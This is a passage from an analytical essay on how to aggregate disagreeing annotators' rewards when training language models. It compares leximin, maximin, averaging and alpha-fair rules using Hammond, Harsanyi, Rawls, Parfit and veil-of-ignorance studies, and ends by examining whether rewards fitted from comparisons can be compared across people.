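If rewards can be any real numbers, no formula can reproduce leximin's ranking. Suppose a function W gave every pair of rewards a number, with higher numbers for pairs that leximin ranks higher. For each x between 0 and 1, W(x, 3) would exceed W(x, 2), leaving an interval between the two numbers. If y is greater than x, leximin ranks (y, 2) above (x, 3), so the interval for y would lie entirely above the interval for x. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, every x would have a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and leximin over real-valued rewards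 can't be expressed as one.

Leximin is also discontinuous. C wins when annotators 1 and 2 both give B exactly 3, but B would win if they both scored it even slightly higher, say 3.001. Under maximin, B's advantage would shrink smoothly to a tie as those scores fell to 3.

Two answers will almost never have exactly the same lowest reward, so leximin applied to raw scores for single answers would nearly always give the same result as maximin. Fitted rewards also carry errors far larger than 0.001, so noise would often decide the close cases. Treating lowest rewards within, say, 1 point of each other as tied would help, but it can produce a cycle. Among the pairs (3, 9), (3.6, 8) and (4.2, 7), the first beats the second and the second beats the third on the higher score, but the third beats the first on the lower one.

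### Computing leximin in stages

A developer can still find the leximin choice by the standard procedure of solving several maximisation problems in turn. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines leximin for lotteries over outcomes, using each person's expected utility. A language model's policy is a lottery of this kind, since it gives each answer a probability.

1. Find the highest level that all annotators can reach together.
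2. Find the annotators who cannot rise above that level unless someone else falls below it, and fix their rewards there.
3. Maximise the lowest reward among the remaining annotators without lowering anyone already fixed, and repeat until nobody remains.

In the example, giving any probability to A brings annotator 1's average below 3, so stage 1 ends with a minimum average of 3 and some mixture of B and C. If the solver returns B, annotators 1 and 2 are both at 3, but only annotator 1 has to stay there, because C would give annotator 2 a 4. Fixing both at 3 would be a mistake, since the next stage would then maximize annotator 3's average and choose B. With only annotator 1 fixed, choosing C with probability c gives annotator 2 an average of 3 + c and annotator 3 an average of 9 − 5c. The lower of these is highest at c = 1, where both equal 4, so the procedure chooses C.

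Every round fixes at least one annotator's score. If each remaining score could be raised separately, a mixture of the policies that raised them would raise them all at once, and the level found in that round would not have been the highest. So N annotators need at most N rounds. With a short list of candidate answers and no mixing, the developer can skip the rounds, sort the scores for each answer and compare the sorted lists.

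Approximate leximin solutions may protect only the worst-off. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* counts a lottery as, for example, a 90% approximation if leximin ranks its expected utilities at least as high as any other lottery's multiplied by 0.9. With positive utilities, a lottery that achieves 95% of the best possible minimum passes this test on the minimum alone, however much worse the second-worst-off person does than under exact leximin.

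Nobody appears to have published a language model trained by leximin. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B with a maximin objective, which corresponds to stage 1 of leximin. Zhong and colleagues provide theory for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, but not for leximin.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives algorithms for a related problem. They keep the policies that come within a set tolerance of the best achievable value on one reward, then maximise the next reward among those, and so on. Measuring the tolerance from the best achievable value avoids the cycle described above. But the algorithms fix the order of the rewards in advance, so one annotator would take priority over another regardless of who was worse off, whereas leximin's order depends on how people fare under each option.

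Adapting such a method would probably require up to one training run per group, plus tests of which groups' rewards can't be raised any further. Those tests would be hard to trust with a neural network, because a group's reward may stop rising when a better policy exists but the optimiser has failed to find it.

### Hammond equity

The axiom most closely associated with leximin concerns a conflict between two people. Suppose everyone else scores two options equally, and one of the two people is worse off than the other under both. Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, requires the choice to go the worse-off person's way, however little that person gains and however much the other loses. In symbols, u is better than v if

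vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ

and everybody else has the same reward in both. This is the strict form used by d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Bosmans and Ooghe require only that u be at least as good as v.

The Pigou-Dalton principle is much weaker than Hammond equity, because it approves only transfers in which the worse-off person receives everything the other gives up. Hammond equity also approves transfers in which almost all of that amount is lost. No exponential rule with a finite α satisfies Hammond equity, since each such rule limits how much one person may lose for another's small gain.

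Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and anonymity (also called symmetry). The proof extends the two-person principle to larger conflicts by taking the better-off people one at a time. For example, if three annotators have rewards of (3, 9, 9), Hammond equity counts raising annotator 1 to 3.5 and cutting annotator 2 to 5 as an improvement. Raising annotator 1 again, to 3.8, and cutting annotator 3 to 5 is also an improvement. Strong Pareto ranks (4, 5, 5) above (3.8, 5, 5), so (4, 5, 5) also ranks above (3, 9, 9). Annotator 1 has gained one point, while annotators 2 and 3 have each lost four. With a thousand better-off annotators, the same argument takes a thousand steps, with a smaller raise for annotator 1 at each.

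Hammond (1979) generalises this point in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. A rule that settles every two-person conflict equitably, in some given sense, must also settle all larger conflicts equitably in that sense if people's welfare can take any pattern and the choice between two options depends only on welfare under those two.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also reach leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They assume that levels of welfare can be compared between people, but gains and losses cannot. Together with strong Pareto, anonymity and two independence conditions, this assumption leaves only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which starts from the best-off person. They then exclude leximax.

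Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity, continuity and weak Pareto, which requires one option to rank above another only when everybody gains. Anyone who accepts Hammond equity and anonymity must therefore give up either continuity or strong Pareto.

| Property | Average | Exponential, α < 0 | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better if one person gains and nobody loses | yes | yes | no | yes |
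| Unaffected by people who score both options equally | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Continuous | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Same ranking if all rewards shift by one constant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same ranking if all rewards are multiplied by one positive number | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hammond equity | no | no | weak form | yes |

By giving up continuity, leximin can combine priority for the worst-off with the other conditions from the previous section and both kinds of invariance.

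Despite its name, Hammond equity doesn't always favour the more equal distribution. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). Hammond equity favours the first list, although it is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. The power rule chooses the second list at ρ = 2 and the first at ρ = 10, so raising the parameter usually called inequality aversion can lead it to choose a distribution that is less equal by those measures. Bosmans shows that any two members of the power family can disagree in this way, even when one distribution is more equal by every measure in a standard class.

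Hammond eventually stopped advocating leximin. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), he traces the equity axiom largely to Amartya Sen's 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*. He welcomed axioms that narrow the field to leximin and utilitarianism, but thought that choosing between them required deeper principles. His later work led him to side with John Harsanyi, who held that people choosing without knowing whose place they will occupy should maximise expected utility.

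## Arguments for and against favouring the worst-off annotator

Harsanyi's view, which Hammond came to share, supports the plain average. The case for leaning towards the worst-off annotator runs as follows.

1. Annotators disagree because they value different things, not because some of them are mistaken.
2. Everyone who uses the model gets the same model.
3. A burden that falls on a few people matters more than the same total spread thinly over many.
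4. The rule for combining rewards should therefore give extra weight to whoever fares worst.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained models with a maximin objective, which they justify mainly by citing Amartya Sen's account of the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the lowest utility. Like the argument above, theirs assumes that a low reward from an annotator means somebody bears a burden.

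### Disagreement about values, and one model for everyone

The annotation studies described earlier found that much disagreement between annotators comes from preferences rather than slips, but these preferences are of more than one kind. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) distinguishes personal preferences, which mostly reflect someone's own interests, from moral preferences, which the same person would form if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Wanting shorter answers is a personal preference, while marking down an answer because it might harm another user is closer to a moral judgment. Overruling that judgment doesn't burden the annotator in the way that an unreadable answer would. There may be good reasons to protect outvoted moral views, such as respect or legitimacy, but the argument above concerns only burdens.

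In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for training one policy for everybody. Developers often can't tell what type of user they are serving, and truth or safety sometimes matters more than individual tastes. The first reason is weak where users can ask for what they want, as they can with length and formatting. It is stronger for refusals, for a model's grasp of a user's dialect, and for effects on people outside the conversation. The case for favouring the worst-off annotator is therefore strongest in those last three cases and weakest in disputes over length, which made up much of the measured disagreement.

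### A few heavy burdens or many light ones

Suppose everyone starts with the same reward. One option takes 10 points from one person, and another takes 1 point from each person in a larger group. The middle column of the table shows how large that group must be for the exponential rule to treat the two options as equally bad. The last column is for a different trade, in which the worst-off person rises from 3 to 3.1 while others fall from 9 to 8. It shows how many people can lose a point before the rule rejects the trade.

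| Rule | 1-point losses that match one 10-point loss | 1-point losses accepted for a gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 10 | 0 |
| α = −0.3 | about 55 | 0 |
| α = −1 | about 12,800 | 22 |
| α = −2 | about 76 million | 4,617 |
| Leximin | no number is enough | any number |

Someone can accept the claim about concentrated burdens without adopting leximin or a rule close to it. At α = −0.3, the heavy loss counts more than five times as much as it does under the average, but the rule still does not allow taking a whole point from even one person to give the worst-off person a tenth of a point.

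In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagines a man named Jones who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones however many people are watching, because we should compare his complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer has one nearly as strong. No finite α gives this result, since enough small losses always add up to more than one large one.

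Leximin doesn't capture the idea either, because a complaint depends partly on how much someone loses, and leximin compares only the rewards people end up with. The answers A, B and C from earlier have rewards of (0, 9, 9), (3, 3, 9) and (3, 4, 4). Compared with each annotator's own best answer, annotator 1 loses three points under A, annotator 2 loses six under B, and annotators 2 and 3 lose five each under C. If only the size of the loss mattered, the worst complaint against A would be smaller than the worst against B or C, even though A ranks lowest under maximin.

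In *Equality* (1979), Thomas Nagel considers how badly off people are as well as how much they would gain. He describes a family that can move to a city, where one child could get treatment for a painful disability, or to a suburb, where the other, healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel finds it more urgent to help the disabled child, but he doesn't treat that urgency as decisive. A negative α resembles this view in giving extra weight to people at low levels, though it adds up everyone's gains and losses, which Nagel's one-to-one comparisons are meant to avoid.

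### Harsanyi's case for the average

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns choices between gambles. It assumes that the preferences of each person and of an impartial observer obey expected utility theory, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everybody else is. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

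Suppose, for example, that one answer gives two annotators rewards of (10, 0), another gives them (0, 10) and a third gives them (5, 5). A policy that gives the first two answers half the time each has an expected reward of 5 for both annotators, so both are indifferent between it and always giving the third answer. The observer must then be indifferent too. Under expected utility theory, the mixed policy's value is the average of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the observer treats the annotators alike, those two values are equal, so (10, 0) is exactly as good as (5, 5).

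At α = −0.3, the exponential rule values (10, 0) at only 2.15. A developer who applies it to single answers would choose a sure (4.9, 4.9) over the mixed policy, which both annotators prefer. Applying the rule to each annotator's average over the whole policy avoids this, but then the observer's preferences no longer obey expected utility theory. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a developer who uses such a rule must accept one of these two problems. The theorem leaves the annotators' weights open, and the essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need a further assumption of equality.

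Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorem in 1977 and 1986 as hardly relevant to social ethics. The problem is that its utilities represent choices between gambles. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that adding up these utilities may not support utilitarianism unless they are connected to well-being. If people were cautious about gambles with their well-being w, so that their utility was −exp(−0.3w), the sum of their utilities would rank options exactly as the exponential rule at α = −0.3 ranks them by well-being, and Harsanyi's conclusion would favour the worse-off.

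Harsanyi replies that utilities of this kind measure how much importance people attach to things. On this view, someone who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't apply to annotators, because they haven't chosen between gambles. A fitted reward lead of 2.2 means that an annotator picks an answer nine times in ten, but we can't infer from it what risks the annotator would take to get that answer.

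Harsanyi's other argument is based on what a rational person would choose with an equal chance of being anybody. With a one-in-three chance of being each annotator, that person would choose A, which has the highest average. Following maximin means acting as though you were certain to be the worst-off, which Harsanyi finds absurd in ordinary life. A follower of maximin who was offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the excellent one because the plane to Chicago might crash.

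Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replies that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first don't depend on the second. This distinction is enough to rebut the plane crash example, but not Harsanyi's examples about distribution, which are harder to answer.

### Priority without levelling down

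Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) describes a position between the average and maximin. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would do so even if nobody were lower down.

Parfit's priority view matches a moderately negative α quite closely. When used to rank answers, the exponential rule adds up one term per person, and each term depends only on that person's reward and grows more slowly as the reward rises. Parfit doesn't say how much extra weight the worse-off should get, so a developer can't derive a specific negative value of α from his view.

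Favouring the worst-off annotator avoids what Parfit called the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is in one way an improvement, even when it helps nobody. Developers face this problem when they judge fairness by the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, because they can close that gap by making the model worse for the best-served group.

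The exponential rule and leximin both avoid the objection, because under either rule a loss that helps nobody always makes an option worse. Under maximin, levelling down never makes an option better, but it doesn't always make it worse, which is why B and D tied.

### Rawls's difference principle

Those who argue for giving absolute priority to the worst-off annotator, the limit of alpha-fairness as alpha goes to infinity, usually cite John Rawls. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his requirement that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". When two options are equally good for the worst-off, Rawls favours leximin, which compares them by the next worst-off, and so on.

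| View | Place in the family | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's average | α = 0 | A |
| Parfit's priority view | moderately negative α, such as −0.3 | B |
| Rawls's principle, applied to rewards | the limit α → −∞ | C under leximin, B or C under maximin |
| Smallest worst loss to any individual | none | A |

Harsanyi argues against the limit with cases where a small gain to one person blocks a large gain to another. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. In another case, the principle requires society to fund very costly treatment that barely helps one severely disabled person, no matter how many others lose their higher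 education. Harsanyi adds that anyone except the worst-off could fairly complain about ancestors who had agreed to such a rule.

Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this a singularly inept defence, since the example can be changed to involve a health service with hundreds of thousands of patients. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

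On numbers alone, Harsanyi seems to be right, but Rawls's limit makes more sense as a claim about kinds of institution. Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society, the institutions that distribute liberties, opportunities and wealth. Scholars disagree about whether a private company can belong to it. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others go by how profound an institution's effects are. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, argues that economists made a similar mistake when they treated the difference principle as the essence of Rawls's work and used it to judge any allocation of resources.

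Rawls also measures advantage in primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever else they want. An annotator who dislikes a model's tone isn't short of any of these. Rawls's defence of the difference principle also needs a baseline from which to measure gains. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls starts from an equal division of income and wealth in *Justice as Fairness* because gains measured from an unjust distribution would be tainted by the unequal bargaining power it created. Language models have no equivalent baseline. A developer could measure gains from the reference model, but that model may already serve some groups better than others.

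So Rawls offers little direct support for maximin over annotators' rewards. The trivial-gain cases are a strong objection to maximin but a much weaker one to a moderate α, as the table of trades shows. Harsanyi himself allowed maximin as an approximation for questions such as income tax, partly because maximin needs less detailed comparisons between people.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

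Rawls and Harsanyi both ask what people would choose without knowing their own position, but predict different answers. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, put the question to 2,508 online participants in five studies.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Their four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would add to the harvest. Participants chose whether to instruct the assistant to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the dense fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants learned which field they had before choosing, while the rest chose behind the veil and learned it afterwards.

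| Study | What was different | Recruits | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic version | 239 | 9.3 times (95% interval 2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | larger, preregistered | 890 | 2.6 times (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | played as a video game | 891 | 2.2 times (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | options labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | no clear effect (p = 0.21) |

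If half of the participants would help the disadvantaged without the veil, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise that share to about 72%. The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept to their choice.

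These results favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, but the evidence is limited because participants could choose only between two extremes. Weidinger and colleagues call the first option prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the minimum outcome, so the studies don't show whether participants supported maximin or a moderate α. They cite earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and others that found support for a mixed rule, which guarantees everyone a floor and then maximises the total, and which chooses B if the floor is 3.

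The wording may also have contributed to the effect. When the researchers removed the phrase about disadvantaged players in study 5 and left only charts, the effect was not clear, though the study was small and may have missed a real effect.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness drove participants' choices more than fear of risk did. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. The stakes were also trees and small sums of money, which mean much the same to everyone, whereas annotators' rewards have no such common unit.

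### Expensive and cruel tastes

An annotator may have the lowest reward simply because they are hard to please. Suppose one person in a thousand scores every answer under 2,000 words close to zero. Maximin could then lead to long answers for the other 999 as well. Rawls avoids this problem by counting primary goods instead of satisfaction, which leaves people responsible for their own tastes. The problem remains with a reward model, because it measures only how well an answer suits the annotator.

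Cruel preferences are an especially serious problem for maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off annotator. One of a thousand annotators might give the lowest score to any answer that treats members of a certain religion with respect. An average gives this person a thousandth of the weight, but maximin may give them all of it. An annotator could also fake such a preference to gain influence.

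The obvious reply is to screen preferences before combining them. Harsanyi argued in a 1977 essay that even a utilitarian should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Rawls reaches a similar result by putting equal basic liberties ahead of the difference principle, so nobody's satisfaction can justify taking away another person's liberties. A developer could similarly apply fixed rules before aggregating preferences.

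But whoever screens the annotators then holds much of the power that the formula was supposed to take away from the majority. A majority can easily mistake an unfamiliar moral view for malice, particularly on questions such as when a model should refuse. Screening decisions matter more as α becomes more negative, because a single annotator who passes the screen can determine the outcome. Even someone who finds the limit attractive in principle therefore has a practical reason to prefer a moderate α.

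### The argument that only the average is well defined

Shirali and colleagues defend the average by requiring a rule to give the same result whatever constant is added to each user type's rewards. They impose this requirement because comparisons can't determine where each type's zero lies, which makes the zero of fitted rewards arbitrary. Their argument doesn't rely on gambles or a veil of ignorance.

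Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy depends on how far apart the combined rewards of two answers are. If f is the rule, and r₁ and r₂ list everyone's rewards for two answers, then

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c)

must be the same for every list of constants c. With c = −r₁, the gap depends only on r₂ − r₁. If f is also continuous, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes maximin and the Nash product. It also excludes the exponential rule at any α other than zero. Shirali and colleagues then choose equal weights, on the ground that unequal ones need strong justification.

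The proposition as worded requires only that the ordering of answers stay the same. That isn't quite enough to imply a weighted sum, because the exponential of the average also gives the same ordering for all constants. The proof works if the differences must stay the same, which is necessary for the policy to stay the same.

The theorem concerns what comparisons can reveal, so it would hold even if maximin were morally right. It covers only rules that use one answer's rewards at a time. Shirali and colleagues note that it therefore does not apply to the Borda count. Nor does it apply to any rule that first subtracts a baseline for each annotator, because the unknown constant then cancels. If gains are measured from each annotator's average score over A, B and C, the lowest gains are −2 for A, −2.33 for B and −3.33 for C. Maximin over these gains is well defined and chooses A, the opposite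 of its choice on the original scores. A developer can therefore use maximin despite the theorem, but "worst-off" then means whoever has gained least.

One of their own examples shows how much turns on values. Three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
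| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Direct Preference Optimization favours the medium summary here, and Shirali and colleagues criticise it for promoting mediocrity. But the medium summary is the only one that gives everybody something, and the exponential rule also chooses it once α is below about −0.21. The dispute is therefore over whether this choice is mediocrity or a fair compromise.

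The average is also hard to learn. The same paper proves that comparisons without any information about annotators aren't enough to determine which answer has the highest average reward. If every type of annotator labels every pair, a developer can recover the average from the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4. Both choose y₁ 36% of the time and both choose y₂ 6% of the time. When they agree, the odds are therefore 6 to 1 in favour of y₁, and the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, which is the sum of the two types' reward differences between y₁ and y₂. With more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly must discard every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy reliably.

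In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types who preferred different lengths, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation redrew the three verdicts on each pair until they matched, which would be slow or impossible with people who firmly disagree. The researchers suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type would be more practical.

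Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice of rule is "inherently a social and policy question" and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their theorem allows this if the weights are fixed in advance. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B scores 4.2, A scores 3.6 and C scores 3.4, and shifting the zero point of anyone's scale doesn't change the order. Annotator 1 gets priority because of their known circumstances, not because of a low score. The drawback is that the extra weight stays the same however well the model comes to serve them.

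### Annotators and the people a model affects

Moral arguments for favouring the worst-off usually concern how well people's lives go, whereas an annotator's reward measures how much they like an answer. Suppose annotator X has a comfortable life, worth 80 on a well-being scale, and gets a reward of 2 from the model. Annotator Y has a hard life, worth 20, and gets a reward of 8. At α = −0.1, the exponential rule applied to rewards counts a small gain to X 1.8 times as much as the same gain to Y. If we could add each reward to the rest of the annotator's well-being and apply the rule to the total, a small gain to Y would count about 220 times as much as the same gain to X. The priority view supports the second calculation, so using it to defend the first can favour the person whose life is going better.

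Many of the people a model affects never annotate anything. Halpern and colleagues note that preference data come from a small subset of evaluators, and that a reward model must generalise from them to a broader population of users. But a model also affects people who are not its users, such as a tenant whose landlord asks it to draft an eviction notice and then judges the draft, or a job applicant whose application it summarises for an employer. Training reflects these people's interests only if some annotator thinks of them.

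Maximin does not protect groups that are missing from the annotator pool. Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum over groups within the population that provides the feedback. A small group among the annotators gains a great deal from this, since its size no longer matters. But a group with no annotators has no reward function, so its reward can't be the lowest, however badly the model serves it. The minority in one of their experiments was a simulated group that liked concise film reviews, which is a reasonable test of an algorithm but not an example of a disadvantaged group.

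The argument for favouring the worst-off annotator is stronger when a low reward reflects a real disadvantage. If a model often misunderstands speakers of a particular dialect, annotators who speak it will give it low scores, which reflect a problem that many users have. The argument's moral force then depends on how the developer chose the groups. If the groups are based on dialect, disability or poverty, maximin or a negative α could protect people who are disadvantaged. Groups that an algorithm finds by clustering similar preferences may differ only in taste, such as whether they like bullet points.

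Developers could also recruit people a model affects as annotators, including those who don't use it, and give them a separate reward function for the prompts that concern them. This would extend the InstructGPT paper's idea of giving extra weight to the minority groups that a text affects. For instance, tenants could judge drafts of eviction notices, though developers would still have to decide how much a tenant's objection should count against a landlord's lawful request.

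Asking other people to speak for the worst-off is cheaper but less reliable. Harsanyi argued that in politics, steelworkers pressing for their own interests at least know what they are talking about, while distant millionaires who fight on their behalf may be badly wrong about what steelworkers want. A well-paid annotator who tries to imagine what a tenant would object to may be wrong in much the same way.

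## Whether one annotator's reward can be compared with another's

A developer who wants to favour the worst-off annotator has to find out who that is. The examples so far assumed that a score of 4 means the same thing whoever gives it. Preference data don't support this assumption, because annotators usually choose between answers instead of scoring them.

### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley-Terry model predicts an annotator's choices only from the differences between that person's rewards. A Bradley-Terry score, if one exists, is therefore unique only up to an additive constant (*Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). Because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, this unknown constant can differ for every annotator and every prompt.

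That constant can change which answer maximin picks. For example, if two annotators' fitted rewards are (2, 0) for answer A and (1, 1) for answer B, the lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so maximin picks B. Adding 3 to both of annotator 2's rewards changes them to (2, 3) for A and (1, 4) for B. The lowest reward is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so maximin picks A. Annotator 2 still prefers B with a probability of 73%, so the developer can't determine which version is right from comparison data, however much they collect.

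The unit may also differ between annotators, because it depends on how predictably each one chooses. Suppose two annotators care equally about the difference between y₁ and y₂, which is worth 2 points to each. Annotator 1 is careful and picks y₁ 88% of the time, as the formula predicts for a lead of 2. Annotator 2 is tired and slips more often, so picks y₁ only 62% of the time. The fitted lead for annotator 2 is then 0.5, the same as for a careful person who cared a quarter as much. The fit therefore makes more consistent annotators appear to care more. Asking annotator 2 the same question many times wouldn't help, because the fitted reward already reflects how often the answer changes.

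*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes a similar point about attention. Without further assumptions, we can't use comparisons to separate what people value from how closely they look or what they pick by default. If attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no reward function that fits the comparisons. For example, if a person's log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of 2 for A over C. If the person gives that last pair half as much attention, the log-odds will be 1 instead, and no set of three rewards fits all three numbers.

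The next table applies both kinds of change to annotator 2's rewards. Doubling them represents the possibility that annotator 2 cares twice as much as the fit suggests.

| Annotator 2's rewards | A | B | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | tie | B | B |
| Plus 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | tie | A | A |
| Doubled | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | B | B | B |
| Halved | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | A | B | B |

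If an annotator always makes the same choice, a larger difference in reward between the options always fits their record better, so no finite difference fits best. Zhong et al. and Park et al. both limit the length of each annotator's parameter vector, and for a perfectly consistent annotator this limit sets the unit of reward.

Zhong and colleagues also add the same constant, C₀, to every party's reward, which keeps the values positive for the Nash product. They point out that C₀ cancels from every comparison, but different choices of it may lead to different best policies. Giving everyone the same C₀ also doesn't make their reward levels comparable, because the rest of the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the answer, and those features have no natural zero. Suppose that in the example above, annotator 1's reward is the answer's first feature and annotator 2's is the second.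 Measuring the second feature from a different origin can add 3 to all of annotator 2's rewards and nothing to annotator 1's.

### What each rule has to compare

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a general way to work out what information a rule needs. It starts with a number for each person under each option. We then decide which changes to those numbers would make no real difference, such as adding the same amount to all of one person's numbers, and require the rule to rank the options the same way before and after any such change. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reviews the consequences of this approach.

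Sen proved that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 still applies to numerical utilities if each person's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit. Arrow showed that a rule makes one person a dictator if it uses only people's rankings, works for every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to the others. Numerical utilities of this kind, as Roberts explains, add only information about how one gap in a person's utilities compares with another, for instance that the gap between x and y is twice the gap between x and z. This comparison takes three options, so a rule that considers two at a time can't use it.

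D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the case where people's gains and losses can be compared in a common unit but each person's zero is arbitrary. They show that ranking options by the sum of utilities is then the only rule that satisfies Arrow-style independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. The zeros don't matter because adding a constant to one person's utilities adds the same amount to every option's sum. Their derivation of leximin, described earlier, instead assumes that levels can be compared but gains and losses cannot. They trace the whole disagreement between the two rules to this difference in what can be compared.

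D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero does not make utilities any more comparable if the zero is arbitrary and units differ between people. For example, if we add 1 to everybody's utilities, then multiply annotator 1's by 2 and annotator 2's by 5, their zeros move by 2 and 5, so they no longer share one.

The Nash rule escapes by bringing a third option, the baseline, into every comparison. It ranks x above y when the product of everyone's ratios

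(gain from x) / (gain from y)

is greater than 1, with all gains measured from the baseline and positive. Changing one person's zero changes neither gain, and changing their unit changes both by the same factor. So the rule needs no common unit, but each person's baseline has to mean something. The philosophical article *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that, read narrowly, the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false, but it defends a broader version. The Nash rule seems a good example of why both readings have a point. It never measures one person's welfare against another's, but it does count a 10% increase in anybody's gain as equally important.

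| Rule | Can each person have an arbitrary zero? | Can each person have an arbitrary unit? | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | no | comparable gains and losses |
| Leximin | no | no | comparable levels |
| Nash product of gains | yes | yes | a meaningful baseline for each person |
| Exponential, finite negative α | no | no | comparable levels and gains, in a fixed unit |

The last row matters because the moral arguments favoured a moderate α over the extremes. Roberts shows that even fully comparable levels and gains aren't enough for a rule that becomes more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If a rule uses only this information and treats (8, 14) as equal to (10, 10), it must treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10) too, because a change of common scale turns one choice into the other. The exponential rule at α of about −0.24 is indifferent between (10,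 10) and (8, 14), but it ranks (9, 12) above (10, 10) and (6, 18) below it. This ranking is possible only because the rule treats the size of one point as fixed.

D'Aspremont and Gevers consider whether leximin is easier to apply because it needs only levels, and conclude that this advantage is probably illusory once people can be compared at all. With preference data, the average is easier to apply, because Bradley-Terry fits provide differences, though in a questionable unit, but no levels.

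### Where a common unit could come from

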